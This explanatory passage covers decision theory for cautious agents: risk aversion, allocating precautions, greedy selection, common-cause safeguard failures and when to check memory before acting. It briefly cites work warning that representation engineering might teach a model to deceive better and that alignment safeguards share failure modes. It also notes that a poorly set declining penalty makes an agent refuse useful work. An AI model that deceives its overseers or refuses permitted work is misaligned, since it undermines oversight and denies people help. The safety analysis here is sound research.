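So far the agent has cared only about expected cost, which makes it risk-neutral. Such an agent values halving the probability of a loss as much as halving its size, since both save the same amount on average. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called lowering the probability of a loss *self-protection* and lowering its size *self-insurance*. Avoiding the sandpits is self-protection, and packing a grappling hook is self-insurance.

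The difference matters to a risk-averse agent, which values each unit of its resources more when it has fewer of them. A more risk-averse agent spends more on self-insurance, which improves its worst outcome as long as the precaution uses fewer resources than it saves when the agent fails. It doesn't necessarily spend more on self-protection, which makes the worst outcome less likely but also worse, because an agent that fails anyway loses what it spent on the precaution in addition to the loss from the failure.

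Suppose an agent has 110 units of resources and a 20% chance of losing 100 of them. It can halve either the probability or the loss, and each option saves an expected 10. The table compares a risk-neutral agent with two risk-averse ones, whose utility from having w units left is ln(w) and −1/w. The second is the more risk-averse. The figures are the most that each agent should pay:

| Agent | To halve the probability, starting with 110 | To halve the loss, starting with 110 | To halve the probability, starting with 200 |
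|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Utility ln(w) | 8.2 | 28 | 12.1 |
| Utility −1/w | 4.7 | 46 | 14.0 |

With 110 units, the most risk-averse agent would spend 46 to halve the loss but wouldn't spend even 5 to halve its probability. Spending 5 would leave it with 5 units after a failure instead of 10. Under its utility function, that makes the failure twice as bad, which exactly cancels the benefit of halving the probability. The agent would also have 5 fewer units whenever nothing went wrong, so it would be worse off overall.

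With 200 units, the agent would still have around 90 left after spending on the precaution and failing. A few units would then matter much less to it, and the more risk-averse agents are willing to spend more on the precaution than the risk-neutral one. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore can't assume making it more risk-averse will make it work harder to prevent failures. If one failure could use up nearly everything the agent has, greater risk aversion may lead it to save its resources for afterwards.

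### The role of prudence

Economists call an agent *prudent* if it keeps more in reserve when its future becomes less certain. This means the third derivative of its utility function is positive, as it is for both risk-averse agents in the table. Prudence can discourage self-protection because the precaution uses up some of the reserve the agent would need after a loss.

Whether a prudent agent spends more or less than a risk-neutral one depends partly on the probability of the loss. The variance of a loss L with probability p is p(1 − p)L², which is highest when p is one half. Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore raises the variance from 0.09L² to 0.16L², while reducing p from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it from 0.16L² to 0.09L². When failure is unlikely, self-protection makes the outcome more predictable, which appeals to a risk-averse agent, but it still uses up part of the reserve.

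Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, work out when the first effect is sure to outweigh the second. They start from the probability of loss that remains after a risk-neutral agent has spent the amount that is best for it. Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier had shown in 2005 that if this probability is at least one half, a prudent agent should spend less than the risk-neutral one. Li and Dionne found a condition under which a risk-averse agent should spend more. For the agent with utility ln(w), it is

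L/(w − L) ≤ (1 − 2p)/(2p),

where p is the remaining probability and w is what the risk-neutral agent would have left if no loss occurred.

If p is 10% and L is 100, the condition holds when the agent would have at least 25 units left after a loss. If p is 1%, about 2 units are enough. Because most serious failures are unlikely, risk aversion will often favour more self-protection, except when a failure would leave the agent with almost nothing. Timing also matters. Li and Dionne's model has a single period, so the precaution reduces what the agent has when the loss occurs. They cite a 2009 result by Mario Menegatti that prudence encourages prevention when the agent takes the precaution one period before the loss would occur.

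Some evidence suggests that prudence affects what people do. *Prudence and prevention – empirical evidence* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2025) compared measures of people's risk preferences with their health behaviour. Prudent people were less likely to have had a flu vaccination, a form of self-protection. The study found no clear relationship between prudence and cancer screening, which lowers the harm from a disease by catching it early. These are correlations, and people have reasons for skipping a vaccination that the model leaves out, so the results support the theory only weakly.

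### When the first actions achieve nothing

The rule of stopping at the first action that isn't worth its cost relies on diminishing returns. It can fail badly when several actions help only in combination. Suppose an agent faces an expected loss of 20 and can make a backup in four steps that cost 1 each. The backup is useless until the agent has finished all four, but it then reduces the expected loss to 2. The total expected cost after each step is:

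| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 6 |

As with buying and packing the grappling hook, the agent has to evaluate the steps together. The whole backup takes four actions and saves 18, but an agent that considered one step at a time would never start. The agent should also consider whether it will be able to finish, because stopping after three steps is the worst choice. Even if it expected to use all four actions every time, a 22% chance of ending up with a working backup would justify starting.

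Returns can also rise gradually before they fall. Willemson notes that a curve proposed by Kjell Hausken breaks Gordon and Loeb's condition of diminishing returns this way. On one such curve, with an expected loss of 20, the first nine actions save about 0.3, 0.9, 2.0, 3.8, 4.9, 4.1, 2.3, 1.0 and 0.4. If each action costs 1, an agent that applied the stopping rule would take no actions and leave the expected loss at 20. The best choice is eight actions, which reduce the total of action costs and remaining expected loss to 8.65. Those eight actions cost 40% of the original expected loss, which is above the 37% ceiling.

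Looking further ahead for actions worth their cost doesn't fully solve the problem. If the expected loss on the same curve were 5, the fifth and sixth actions would save 1.2 and 1.0, slightly more than they cost. But six actions would bring the total expected cost to 7, so an agent that hasn't started should do nothing. An agent that has already taken four should take the next two, because it can't recover what it has spent. The safest method is to calculate the total expected cost for every number of actions, including zero, and choose the number with the lowest total.

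### When another round does harm

The marginal benefit of repeating an action can also become negative. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study AI agents that check a plan, revise it and check it again. A revision may fix a faulty plan, but it may also spoil a correct one. If b is the probability that the current plan is correct, α the probability that a revision fixes a faulty plan, and β the probability that it spoils a correct one, another revision changes the probability of a correct plan by

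(1 − b)α − bβ.

This is positive only while b is below α/(α + β). Suppose revisions fix 30% of faulty plans and spoil 10% of correct ones, so the limit is 75%. Revising a plan that is 80% likely to be correct lowers that to 78%. Now suppose the plan is 60% likely to be correct, a faulty plan would cost 100, and each revision costs 1. Successive revisions save an expected 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 and 0.8. The agent should stop after four revisions, when the plan is about 73% likely to be correct, because the fifth would save less than it costs.

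The difference can be large when revisions are unreliable. In one deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues compared their stopping rule with always revising five times. The rule raised the share of correct final answers by 60.6 percentage points and used an average of 0.72 revisions. In some of their measurements, revising a correct plan spoiled it about 94% of the time.

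The checker may reject correct plans and approve faulty ones, so the agent can't just keep revising until the checker approves. Wu and colleagues show that the approval rate can keep rising while the share of correct plans falls. Their rule instead estimates b from repeated checks, and α and β from up to 300 revisions whose results someone has labelled correct or faulty. These estimates need only be accurate enough to show whether another revision would help. If the checker is too unreliable even for that, Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the existing plan unless a revised one does better in the checks by a sufficient margin.

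## Dividing actions among several failures

Most plans can fail in more than one way, and an action spent on one failure isn't available for another. How much the next action saves depends on both the expected loss from a failure and how well the available actions reduce it. Dividing actions in proportion to expected loss, the obvious approach, ignores the second factor. It gives two failures with the same expected loss the same number of actions, even if actions work better against one of them.

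Suppose failure A has a probability of 0.2 and would cost 100, and each action against it halves the probability. Failure B has a probability of 0.02 and would cost 1,000, and each action against it lowers the probability by a fifth. Both have an expected loss of 20. The benefit of each successive action is:

| Action | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 3.2 |
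| Third | 2.5 | 2.56 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| Fifth | 0.63 | 1.64 |

An agent with five actions should take the ones with the five largest benefits in the table: 10, 5, 4, 3.2 and 2.56. It therefore takes two actions against A and three against B, for a total benefit of 24.76 and a residual risk of 15.24. Taking all five against A would give a benefit of only 19.4, and taking all five against B would give 13.4.

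The best split depends on how many actions the agent can take. An agent with only two should use both against A. If each action costs 1 and there is no limit, the agent can apply the stopping rule for a single failure to A and B separately, which gives four actions against A and seven against B. B eventually receives more actions, even though the first ones go to A, because B's risk falls slowly.

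### Measures that help against both failures

If the agent can also use a shared measure that takes three actions and halves both probabilities, the measure saves 10 from each failure, or 20 in all, and leaves two actions. The next two actions against A would save 5 and 2.5, while the next one against B would save 2, so the agent should spend both on A. The total benefit is then 27.5, which is 2.74 more than the agent could achieve without the shared measure.

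Adding up the separate benefits gives a different answer. The shared measure saves 20 on its own, and two actions against A save 15 on their own, which makes 35. But that total includes 25 from A, whose whole expected loss is 20. Together, the three actions halve A's expected loss three times, which saves 17.5. The sum counts the other 7.5 twice, because an action can't prevent an accident that the shared measure has already prevented.

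The agent therefore has to recompute the benefits after each choice. Suppose again that each action costs 1 and there is no limit on the number of actions. Once the agent has taken the shared measure, only three more actions against A and four more against B are worth taking. If it kept to its original plan of four against A and seven against B, it would take four extra actions, which would cost 4 and save about 2.6.

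### When the best next action is good enough

Always taking the action with the largest benefit is called a greedy method. In the first example, it gives the best possible result because the benefits fall down each column, so five greedy choices always collect the five largest numbers in the table. This works when losses from different failures add together, all actions require the same resources, each action affects only one failure, and each further action against a failure saves less than the one before.

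A greedy agent can choose badly when several actions prevent the same failure. Suppose there are six possible failures, each with an expected loss of 10, and the agent can take two of three actions. The first action eliminates failures 1, 2 and 3, the second eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and the third eliminates 2, 3, 4 and 5. A greedy agent starts with the third action, which saves 40. Either of the others then adds only 10, for a total of 50. The first two actions together would have saved 60.

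There is a limit to how badly this can go if the benefits are *submodular*, which means that an action never adds more to a larger set of actions than to a smaller one. Let f(S) be the total benefit of a set of actions S. Then f is submodular if, whenever S is part of a larger set T and x is an action outside T,

f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T).

Actions that each remove a fixed share of the remaining risk satisfy this condition. If the agent can take any k of the available actions, and extra actions never do harm, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit (see the survey by Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*).

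The proof uses the gap between the current benefit and the largest benefit that k actions can give. At any point, taking all k actions in the best set would close this gap. Since returns diminish, at least one of those actions must close at least 1/k of it by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e. With two actions, at most a quarter remains, so greedy choices give at least 75% of the largest benefit. The agent in the example got 83%.

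The guarantee improves when actions overlap less. If every action keeps at least half of its stand-alone benefit, however many others the agent takes, the greedy method achieves at least 79% of the best possible total benefit. If the benefits add without any overlap, it achieves 100%.

Submodularity also reduces how many benefits the agent has to recompute. The benefit of adding an action can't rise as the agent takes more actions, so a benefit computed earlier is an upper limit on the current one. The agent can first recompute the benefit of the action that had the highest earlier value. If the new value still exceeds the earlier values for all the other actions, the agent doesn't need to recompute those.

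None of this holds when actions help only in combination. Suppose a thief can enter a building by the front door or the back door, the expected loss is 20, and locking each door takes one action. Locking one door saves nothing because the thief will use the other, but locking both saves 20. A greedy agent would value each lock at zero and instead choose any other action that saved even 0.1.

Dutta and colleagues describe the *submodularity ratio*, which measures how far a problem departs from submodularity. It is the lowest ratio, across groups of actions, of the sum of their separate benefits to their joint benefit. For the two doors it is 0/20, so the greedy method has no guarantee. If some thieves gave up when they met one locked door, so that each lock alone saved 4, the ratio would be 8/20 = 0.4 and the guarantee would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

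The agent can fix this by treating both locks as a single option that takes two actions, as with buying and packing the grappling hook. It can't always do this for every combination, since 20 actions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But if it lists every way each failure could happen, it will know which actions to group.

### The knapsack problem

Actions usually differ in the resources they use as well as in their benefit. The general problem is to choose a set S that maximizes f(S) while the total resources its actions use stay within a budget. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to carry under a weight limit. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) models computer security with a multiple-choice version, in which the defender picks one level of each control. The example with A and B also fits this version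 if the agent picks one number of actions for each failure.

When measures use different amounts of the budget, choosing the one with the largest benefit can give a very poor result. An agent with a budget of 5 units might choose one measure that uses 5 and saves 11, when it could have chosen five that use 1 and save 10 each. Choosing by benefit per unit avoids that mistake but allows another. With a budget of 100, the agent might first choose a measure that uses 1 and saves 2, leaving too little for one that uses 100 and saves 100.

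A simple fix is to take the better of two options: the set chosen by benefit per action, or the best single measure the agent has enough actions for. Dutta and colleagues explain that this guarantees about 32% of the best possible benefit if the benefits are submodular. Starting the method from every set of up to three measures that the agent has enough actions for, and keeping the best result, raises the guarantee to 63%. If the list is short, the agent can check every combination instead, since 20 measures have only about a million. This also finds pairs such as the two locks.

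Current AI models do not divide a budget well. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each model six problems at a time in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one shared budget of output text or tool actions. A failure here is an unsolved problem. The team had also run each model on every problem separately at several budget levels, and used the results to calculate the best division as a multiple-choice knapsack problem. That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working on programming problems without tools and with a fifth of the budget it would normally use, solved an average of 1.38 problems out of six, compared with 3.12 for the calculated division.

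Some of this gap is probably due to the optimizer's curse, because the knapsack solution was both chosen and scored using success rates from only five runs at each level. But even an equal split beat at least three of the six main models when they had no tools and 80% of their normal budget. Without tools, the models also did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random, so they seem to have spent the budget on the problems that came first.

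Requiring a model to try every problem briefly before spending a second action on any of them helped only in some subjects. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score with tools from 2.60 to 4.10, but lowered another model's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing a program shows which problems deserve more work, whereas a brief attempt at a mathematics problem uses up budget and reveals little.

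### When any one failure is fatal

Expected losses add only if a second failure does further damage after the first. If any one failure ends the task, the agent needs to avoid all of them, and if the failures are independent, the chance of that is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Adding the failure probabilities instead makes little difference when failures are unlikely. The chance of avoiding both A and B is 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, and subtracting both failure probabilities from 1 gives 0.78.

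When success is unlikely, the action that adds more percentage points to one chance can be the worse choice. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, though it looks like a much smaller improvement, because it makes the overall chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% rather than 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

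They also derive the best way to divide a budget. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk without further spending, and a the increase in that chance from each unit of spending. After v units, the chance is s + av, so one more unit raises it by a proportion of about

a/(s + av) = 1/(s/a + v).

The agent should therefore start with the risk that has the lowest s/a and spend actions on it until its s/a + v equals the next-lowest s/a. It should then divide actions equally between those two risks until s/a + v for each equals the third-lowest s/a, and continue this way until it has no extra actions left.

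In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 participants each divided a hypothetical $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports a similar result from a game in which players had a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their earnings in each round. Each small payment halved the chance for that round. Players paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the large ones.

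### Two dependent risks

For a risk-neutral agent whose losses add, a danger it can't affect has no bearing on its other precautions. Risk aversion changes this. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, study a risk-averse agent that may suffer a loss l with probability p and a loss g with probability q. A constant k describes how the two depend on each other:

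| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both losses | kpq |
| Only l | p(1 − kq) |
| Only g | q(1 − kp) |
| Neither | 1 − p − q + kpq |

The risks are independent if k is 1. They tend to occur together if k is above 1, as with flood and wind damage. They tend to occur separately if k is below 1, as with injuries to a firm's workers and its customers' unpaid debts, which tend to rise at different points in the business cycle.

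The agent pays for prevention in one period and may suffer the losses in the next. Suppose first that it can reduce only p. Let α be the utility that it loses from l when g hasn't happened, and β the utility that it loses from l when g has. Because the agent is risk-averse, β is larger than α. The benefit of a small reduction in p is proportional to

(1 − kq)α + kqβ.

Without the second risk, the value of prevention would be proportional to α alone. Since β is larger than α, adding the second risk makes prevention more valuable whenever k is above zero, even if the two losses tend not to occur together.

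For example, suppose the agent will have 110 units in the second period, each loss would take 50, its utility is ln(w), and q is 0.2. Then α is ln(110/60) = 0.61 and β is ln(60/10) = 1.79. If the risks are independent, reducing p is worth 39% more than it would be without the second risk. It is worth 78% more if k is 2, and 20% more if k is 0.5. The second risk raises the value of reducing p unless k is zero, because the two losses then never occur together.

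This result is surprising because a risk that is negatively correlated with the insured one can partly offset it and so reduce the demand for insurance. In this model neither risk can bring a gain, so neither offsets the other. The result requires risk aversion but not prudence. It also depends on the agent paying in the earlier period, because the second risk then doesn't affect how much utility the agent loses by paying.

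Now suppose the agent can reduce both probabilities, and a government forces it to spend more on reducing q. Courbage and colleagues prove that it will spend less on reducing p, for two reasons. It has less money left in the first period, so each further payment hurts more. And because g is now less likely, l is less likely to happen together with g, which is when l would hurt most. They warn that a safety rule for one risk could therefore increase other risks enough to cancel or even outweigh its benefit. The model shows which way spending will move but not by how much, so it can't establish how often this happens.

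A fixed budget can have the same effect on an agent that isn't risk-averse. In the example with A and B, a rule requiring four actions against B would leave only one for A. B's expected loss would fall by a further 2.05, but A's would rise by 5, so the total expected loss would rise by 2.95.

Courbage and colleagues also find that stronger dependence between the risks raises total spending on prevention, provided that each extra unit of spending removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the unit before it. Spending rises on whichever risk the agent can reduce more efficiently, but it may rise or fall on the other.

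### Common causes

Failures often depend on each other because they share a cause, and the agent may be able to act on that cause directly. The same is true when safeguards fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the safeguards fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

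Even a rare common cause of failure can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except that one fault, with a probability of 1%, disables them all. The probability of disaster is then about 1%. An eleventh safeguard that the same fault could disable would make almost no difference, but an action that halved the probability of the fault would halve the risk.

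An agent should judge a new safeguard by how much it lowers the chance that all the safeguards fail together, not by how reliable it is alone. If the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance.

Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Three of them, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor, shared almost all the weaknesses that Dung and Mai considered. Six of the seven could fail if a system behaved well in training but applied the wrong lessons in new situations. Dung and Mai based these judgements on the literature and call them exploratory. They didn't measure how often any two techniques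 fail together.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that compared programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. An agent that collects five opinions from similar models should therefore expect a much smaller benefit than it would calculate by assuming independence.

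### Precautions that create new failures

A precaution against one failure can introduce another. A second copy of a database protects against deletion but gives a thief another place to steal it from. Dung and Mai point out that representation engineering, which alters a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity, might train the model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest.

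Before comparing options, the agent should subtract the expected loss of any new failure an option creates. The shared measure against A and B improved the best total by 2.74. If it also created a failure with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 800, the expected loss would be 8, so the agent should go back to two actions against A and three against B. The measure is worth using only if the new expected loss is below 2.74.

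Precautions can also interfere with each other, and then the greedy method may do very badly even if returns diminish. Suppose an agent with nine actions could install nine alarms that save 10 each. Cutting the building's power would save 11 by preventing electrical fires, but would disable every alarm. A greedy agent would cut the power first and finish with a benefit of 11 instead of 90. Dutta and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. They also describe a method that picks at random from the k best next actions at each of k steps. It achieves at least 37% of the best benefit on average, as long as no combination of actions has a negative total benefit.

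### Ranking by risk score

Many organizations score each danger by multiplying its probability by its impact, then work down the list until the money runs out. A and B would tie on this list, although the first action against A saves 10 and the first against B saves only 4. A danger with an expected loss of 50 would rank above both, even if no available action could reduce that loss.

In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (2012), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox tested such formulas in simulations and found that they could achieve as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same spending. Ranking measures by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few measures. The simulated measures didn't interact, so an agent with overlapping measures shouldn't expect such good results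 from a ranking it never recomputes.

Replacing numbers with levels adds another source of error. A risk matrix sorts probability and loss into levels such as low and high, and gives each combination a priority. Suppose any probability above 0.5 and any loss above 50 count as high. A danger with a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 55 is high on both, while a danger with a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 100 is high only on loss. The matrix ranks the first danger higher, but its expected loss is about 30 and the second's is 49. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that when the least likely events cause the largest losses, as is common in terrorism assessments, a matrix can reverse the true ranking and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

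Scores from AI systems can have a similar weakness. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026), which covers dividing a limited budget for checking language model output, cautions that the same score can be more useful for a decision in one setting than in another. A designer should test whether scores are comparable before using them to divide actions between two kinds of task.

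Ranking measures by their expected savings is better than ranking dangers, but it still ignores how the savings vary together. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) argues that no priority list can get the most from a budget when risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, and recommends choosing a whole portfolio instead. For example, suppose three measures each have a 50% chance of saving 20 and otherwise save nothing, and that their savings add. The first two rely on the same untested assumption, so they work or fail together, and the third is independent. Any two save 20 on average, but the first two have a 50% chance of saving nothing, while the first and third have only a 25% chance. A risk-neutral agent can take either pair, but a risk-averse one should take the first and third, even though all three measures have the same score.

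## Deciding whether to check before acting

Suppose an agent is about to send a parcel to an address that the customer gave it sixty days ago. It could confirm the address first, but this helps only if the answer might change what the agent does, because checking doesn't affect whether the customer has moved.

The example comes from *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, which points out that the right decision depends on the parcel as well as the address. The agent should send routine documents without checking, but if the parcel contains something valuable, it should confirm the address, and keep the parcel if it can't.

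### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent will send the parcel whatever the check shows. Let b(z) be the probability that the world is in state z, and L(a, z) the loss from taking action a in that state. After seeing a result o, the agent updates its probabilities to b(z | o). Averaged over the possible results, the expected loss of action a is

Σₒ P(o) Σ_z b(z | o) L(a, z) = Σ_z L(a, z) Σₒ P(o) b(z | o) = Σ_z b(z) L(a, z),

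which is what it was before the check. The last step holds because the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to the original ones. A reassuring result lowers the expected loss, a worrying one raises it, and the two cancel. The agent has only lost the cost of checking. If it rated each check by how much it would reduce the expected loss of the action already planned, it would never check anything.

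The proof assumes that the check leaves the world unchanged. If phoning the customer also prompts them to wait at home for the parcel, the call is partly a mitigating action and can be worth making for that reason alone.

Ronald Howard's theory of information value, published in 1966, compares the best choice without the information to the best choice with it:

value of information = minₐ E[L(a)] − Σₒ P(o) minₐ E[L(a) | o].

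The result of a check never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it, and it has no value if the same action is best whatever the result. A check is worth making if its value outweighs the time and effort it takes. The earlier two-minute booking check was worth making because the agent would correct any mistake it found. If the agent had to submit the booking whatever the result, the check would have wasted two minutes.

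Howard gave the example of a company bidding for a contract, which it wins if it bids less than every rival. Suppose the company's costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 200. Its best bid is 125, for an expected profit of 28.1. Knowing its exact costs before bidding would raise the expected profit to only 29.2. Knowing the lowest rival bid instead would double the expected profit to 56.3, because the company could bid just below its rival or stay out. Learning the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, so the amount of uncertainty a check removes is a poor guide to its value.

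The value of clairvoyance, or perfect information, is also an upper limit on the value of any real check. If even perfect information wouldn't justify the resources a check uses, the agent can skip the check without estimating how accurate it is.

### When to proceed, check or decline

An agent that doubts its information can often proceed, check first, or decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* works out which option is best when the action depends on one premise and the agent has one check available. Suppose an agent has a parcel to send, and there is a 0.2 chance that the address is wrong. The check gives the right answer 90% of the time and costs 0.5, while declining costs 5. Let θ be the cost of sending the parcel to a wrong address.

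The check confirms the address with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After that, the chance that the address is wrong is 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%. If the check contradicts the address, the chance that it is wrong rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. An agent that sends the parcel after a confirmation and otherwise declines has an expected cost of

0.5 + 0.02θ + 0.26 × 5 = 1.8 + 0.02θ.

Sending the parcel without checking has an expected cost of 0.2θ, which is lower when θ is below 10. Declining without checking costs 5, which is lower when θ is above 160. The agent should check only in between:

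| Cost of an error | Proceed | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | Proceed |
| 20 | 4 | 2.2 | 5 | Check |
| 100 | 20 | 3.8 | 5 | Check |
| 200 | 40 | 5.5 | 5 | Decline |

When an error costs 5, the agent would send the parcel even after a bad result, because a 69% chance of losing 5 is better than declining, which always costs 5. When an error costs 200, it would decline even after a good result, because a 2.7% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 5.4, more than the 5 it costs to decline. The check can't change the decision in either case. It is most useful when an error costs 25, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between sending and declining, and the check saves 2.7 after its own cost.

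The agent should stop checking when the stakes are highest because this check is wrong one time in ten, which is too often to justify an action that could cost 200. With a perfect check, the expected cost would be 1.5 for any θ above 5, so the agent would never decline without checking first. Even at the highest stakes, a perfect check would be worth up to 4, because it would avoid the cost of declining 80% of the time.

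The limits also depend on the penalty for declining. If it were 50 instead of 5, the agent should proceed without checking when the penalty for an error is at most 75, and check first when it is between 75 and 1,825. An agent will refuse useful work if its designer sets the penalty for declining too low, and will take risks to avoid refusing if it is set too high.

### Checks that help only together

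Declining at an error cost of 200 is right only if the agent has a single check. Suppose it has a second check that has the same cost and accuracy and fails independently of the first. If both confirm the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.3%, which is low enough to send the parcel. The agent should make the second check only if the first confirms the address. The expected cost of this plan is 3.02, made up of 0.87 for checking, 1.75 for declining after a bad result and 0.4 for errors that both checks miss. Declining at once costs 5. With both checks available, checking is worthwhile up to an error cost of 1,190, compared with 160 for a single check.

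An agent that values one check at a time would miss this, because neither check can change its decision alone, just as buying a grappling hook doesn't help unless the agent also packs it. Two pieces of information can also be worth slightly more together than the sum of their separate values, even when each is useful by itself. For Howard's company, learning both its own costs and the rival bid would be worth 30.2, while the separate values add up to 29.2.

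The software gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* decides whether to check by looking up to two checks ahead. It first computes the value of each available check, minus a penalty for making it, assuming it will stop after that check. If any value is positive, it makes the check with the highest one. If none is, it recomputes the values, this time allowing for one more check after the result. After each check, it updates its probabilities and starts over.

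On the data the researchers used to tune the gate, the second look raised the share of safe actions allowed from 17% to 100%, and the gate still approved no harmful ones. The average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21, because the gate had previously declined most actions without checking. The second look would still miss three checks that help only in combination, and a second check adds little if it uses the same outdated record as the first.

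### A test with outdated memories

The researchers tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent uses tools to send messages and change device settings. In one session, the agent stored facts it had observed or a user had told it. The researchers then applied one of ten conditions without telling the agent. These included changing nothing, changing something irrelevant, and making the only relevant check unreliable or unavailable. The agent worked from memory until it proposed an action that would change something, and the gate then determined how to handle that action. If a check showed that a premise was false, the agent could propose another action. The researchers ran the main test's 640 cases three times, with different random errors in the checks each time.

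The static policy in the table had the same probabilities and checks as the adaptive gate but chose all its checks beforehand. The approval figures leave out 40 cases in which the agent had misunderstood the task.

| Policy | Average cost of checking | Cases with a harmful approval | Cases where an approved action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 66.7% | 100% | 68.2% |
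| Always check everything | 1.976 | 23.7% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Static policy | 1.843 | 0% | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| Adaptive gate | 1.219 | 0% | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Choosing each check based on earlier results reduced the cost of checking by 34%. A policy that ran every check cost more and still approved many harmful actions, because after the last check it proceeded without comparing the remaining risk with the cost of declining.

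The gate was less cautious than its 44% approval rate suggests, because two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful by design and it allowed every safe one. Some of the actions it approved were replacements that the agent proposed after a check. The completion figures are less useful than they look, because the agent could complete a task and still do harm. When it always proceeded, it did some harm in 69% of cases and completed the task in 68%, so it did both in at least 37%.

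The record of no harmful approvals covers about 400 different harmful proposals. By the rule for clean records, even a fair sample of that size couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 0.75%. With the gate in place, 7% of runs still ended in a harmful action, including runs where the agent had misunderstood the task.

In another experiment, the team kept the action and the memory the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases. At the highest loss level, it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss approved them 64% of the time.

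The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, where the researchers reused only the part of the gate that decides when to check. Compared with always proceeding, the gate cut the share of runs with a harmful action from 19.5% to 10%, but it also cut the share of completed tasks from 35.5% to 28%. It therefore lost about 0.8 completed tasks for each harmful run it prevented, and spent 22 units on checks. That exchange is worth making to prevent a serious harm such as a lost file, but not to prevent a misplaced reminder.

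### Searching and asking

Besides testing its memory, an agent can look something up or ask its user. Ding and colleagues studied whether giving language models the relevant probabilities improves these choices. They began with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The model, Qwen3-8B, could commit to a box or look inside one first, but each look multiplied the final reward by a factor γ below 1. When the model had the probabilities and could reason before answering, it followed the researchers' rule in 94% of puzzles. It did so in 23% without the probabilities and in 20% when it had them but could not reason first.

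Their rule is to commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to look inside it. This is right for two boxes, where one look shows which to choose, but it can lead to too much checking with three. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and γ is 0.6, the rule requires a look. Committing at once has an expected reward of 0.5, while looking first gives at most 0.48, because the first look may leave two boxes to choose between.

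In a more realistic test, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could search for a relevant text before each answer. Searching raised its accuracy from 23% to 58% but reduced the reward to between 10% and 65% of its full value. The average reward was 0.213 when the model always searched and 0.226 when it never did. It rose to 0.283 when the model decided for itself whether to search, and to 0.293 when the model also had an estimate of its chance of knowing the answer. That estimate came from the model's own stated confidence, after a correction that reduced its average error from 0.62 to 0.03.

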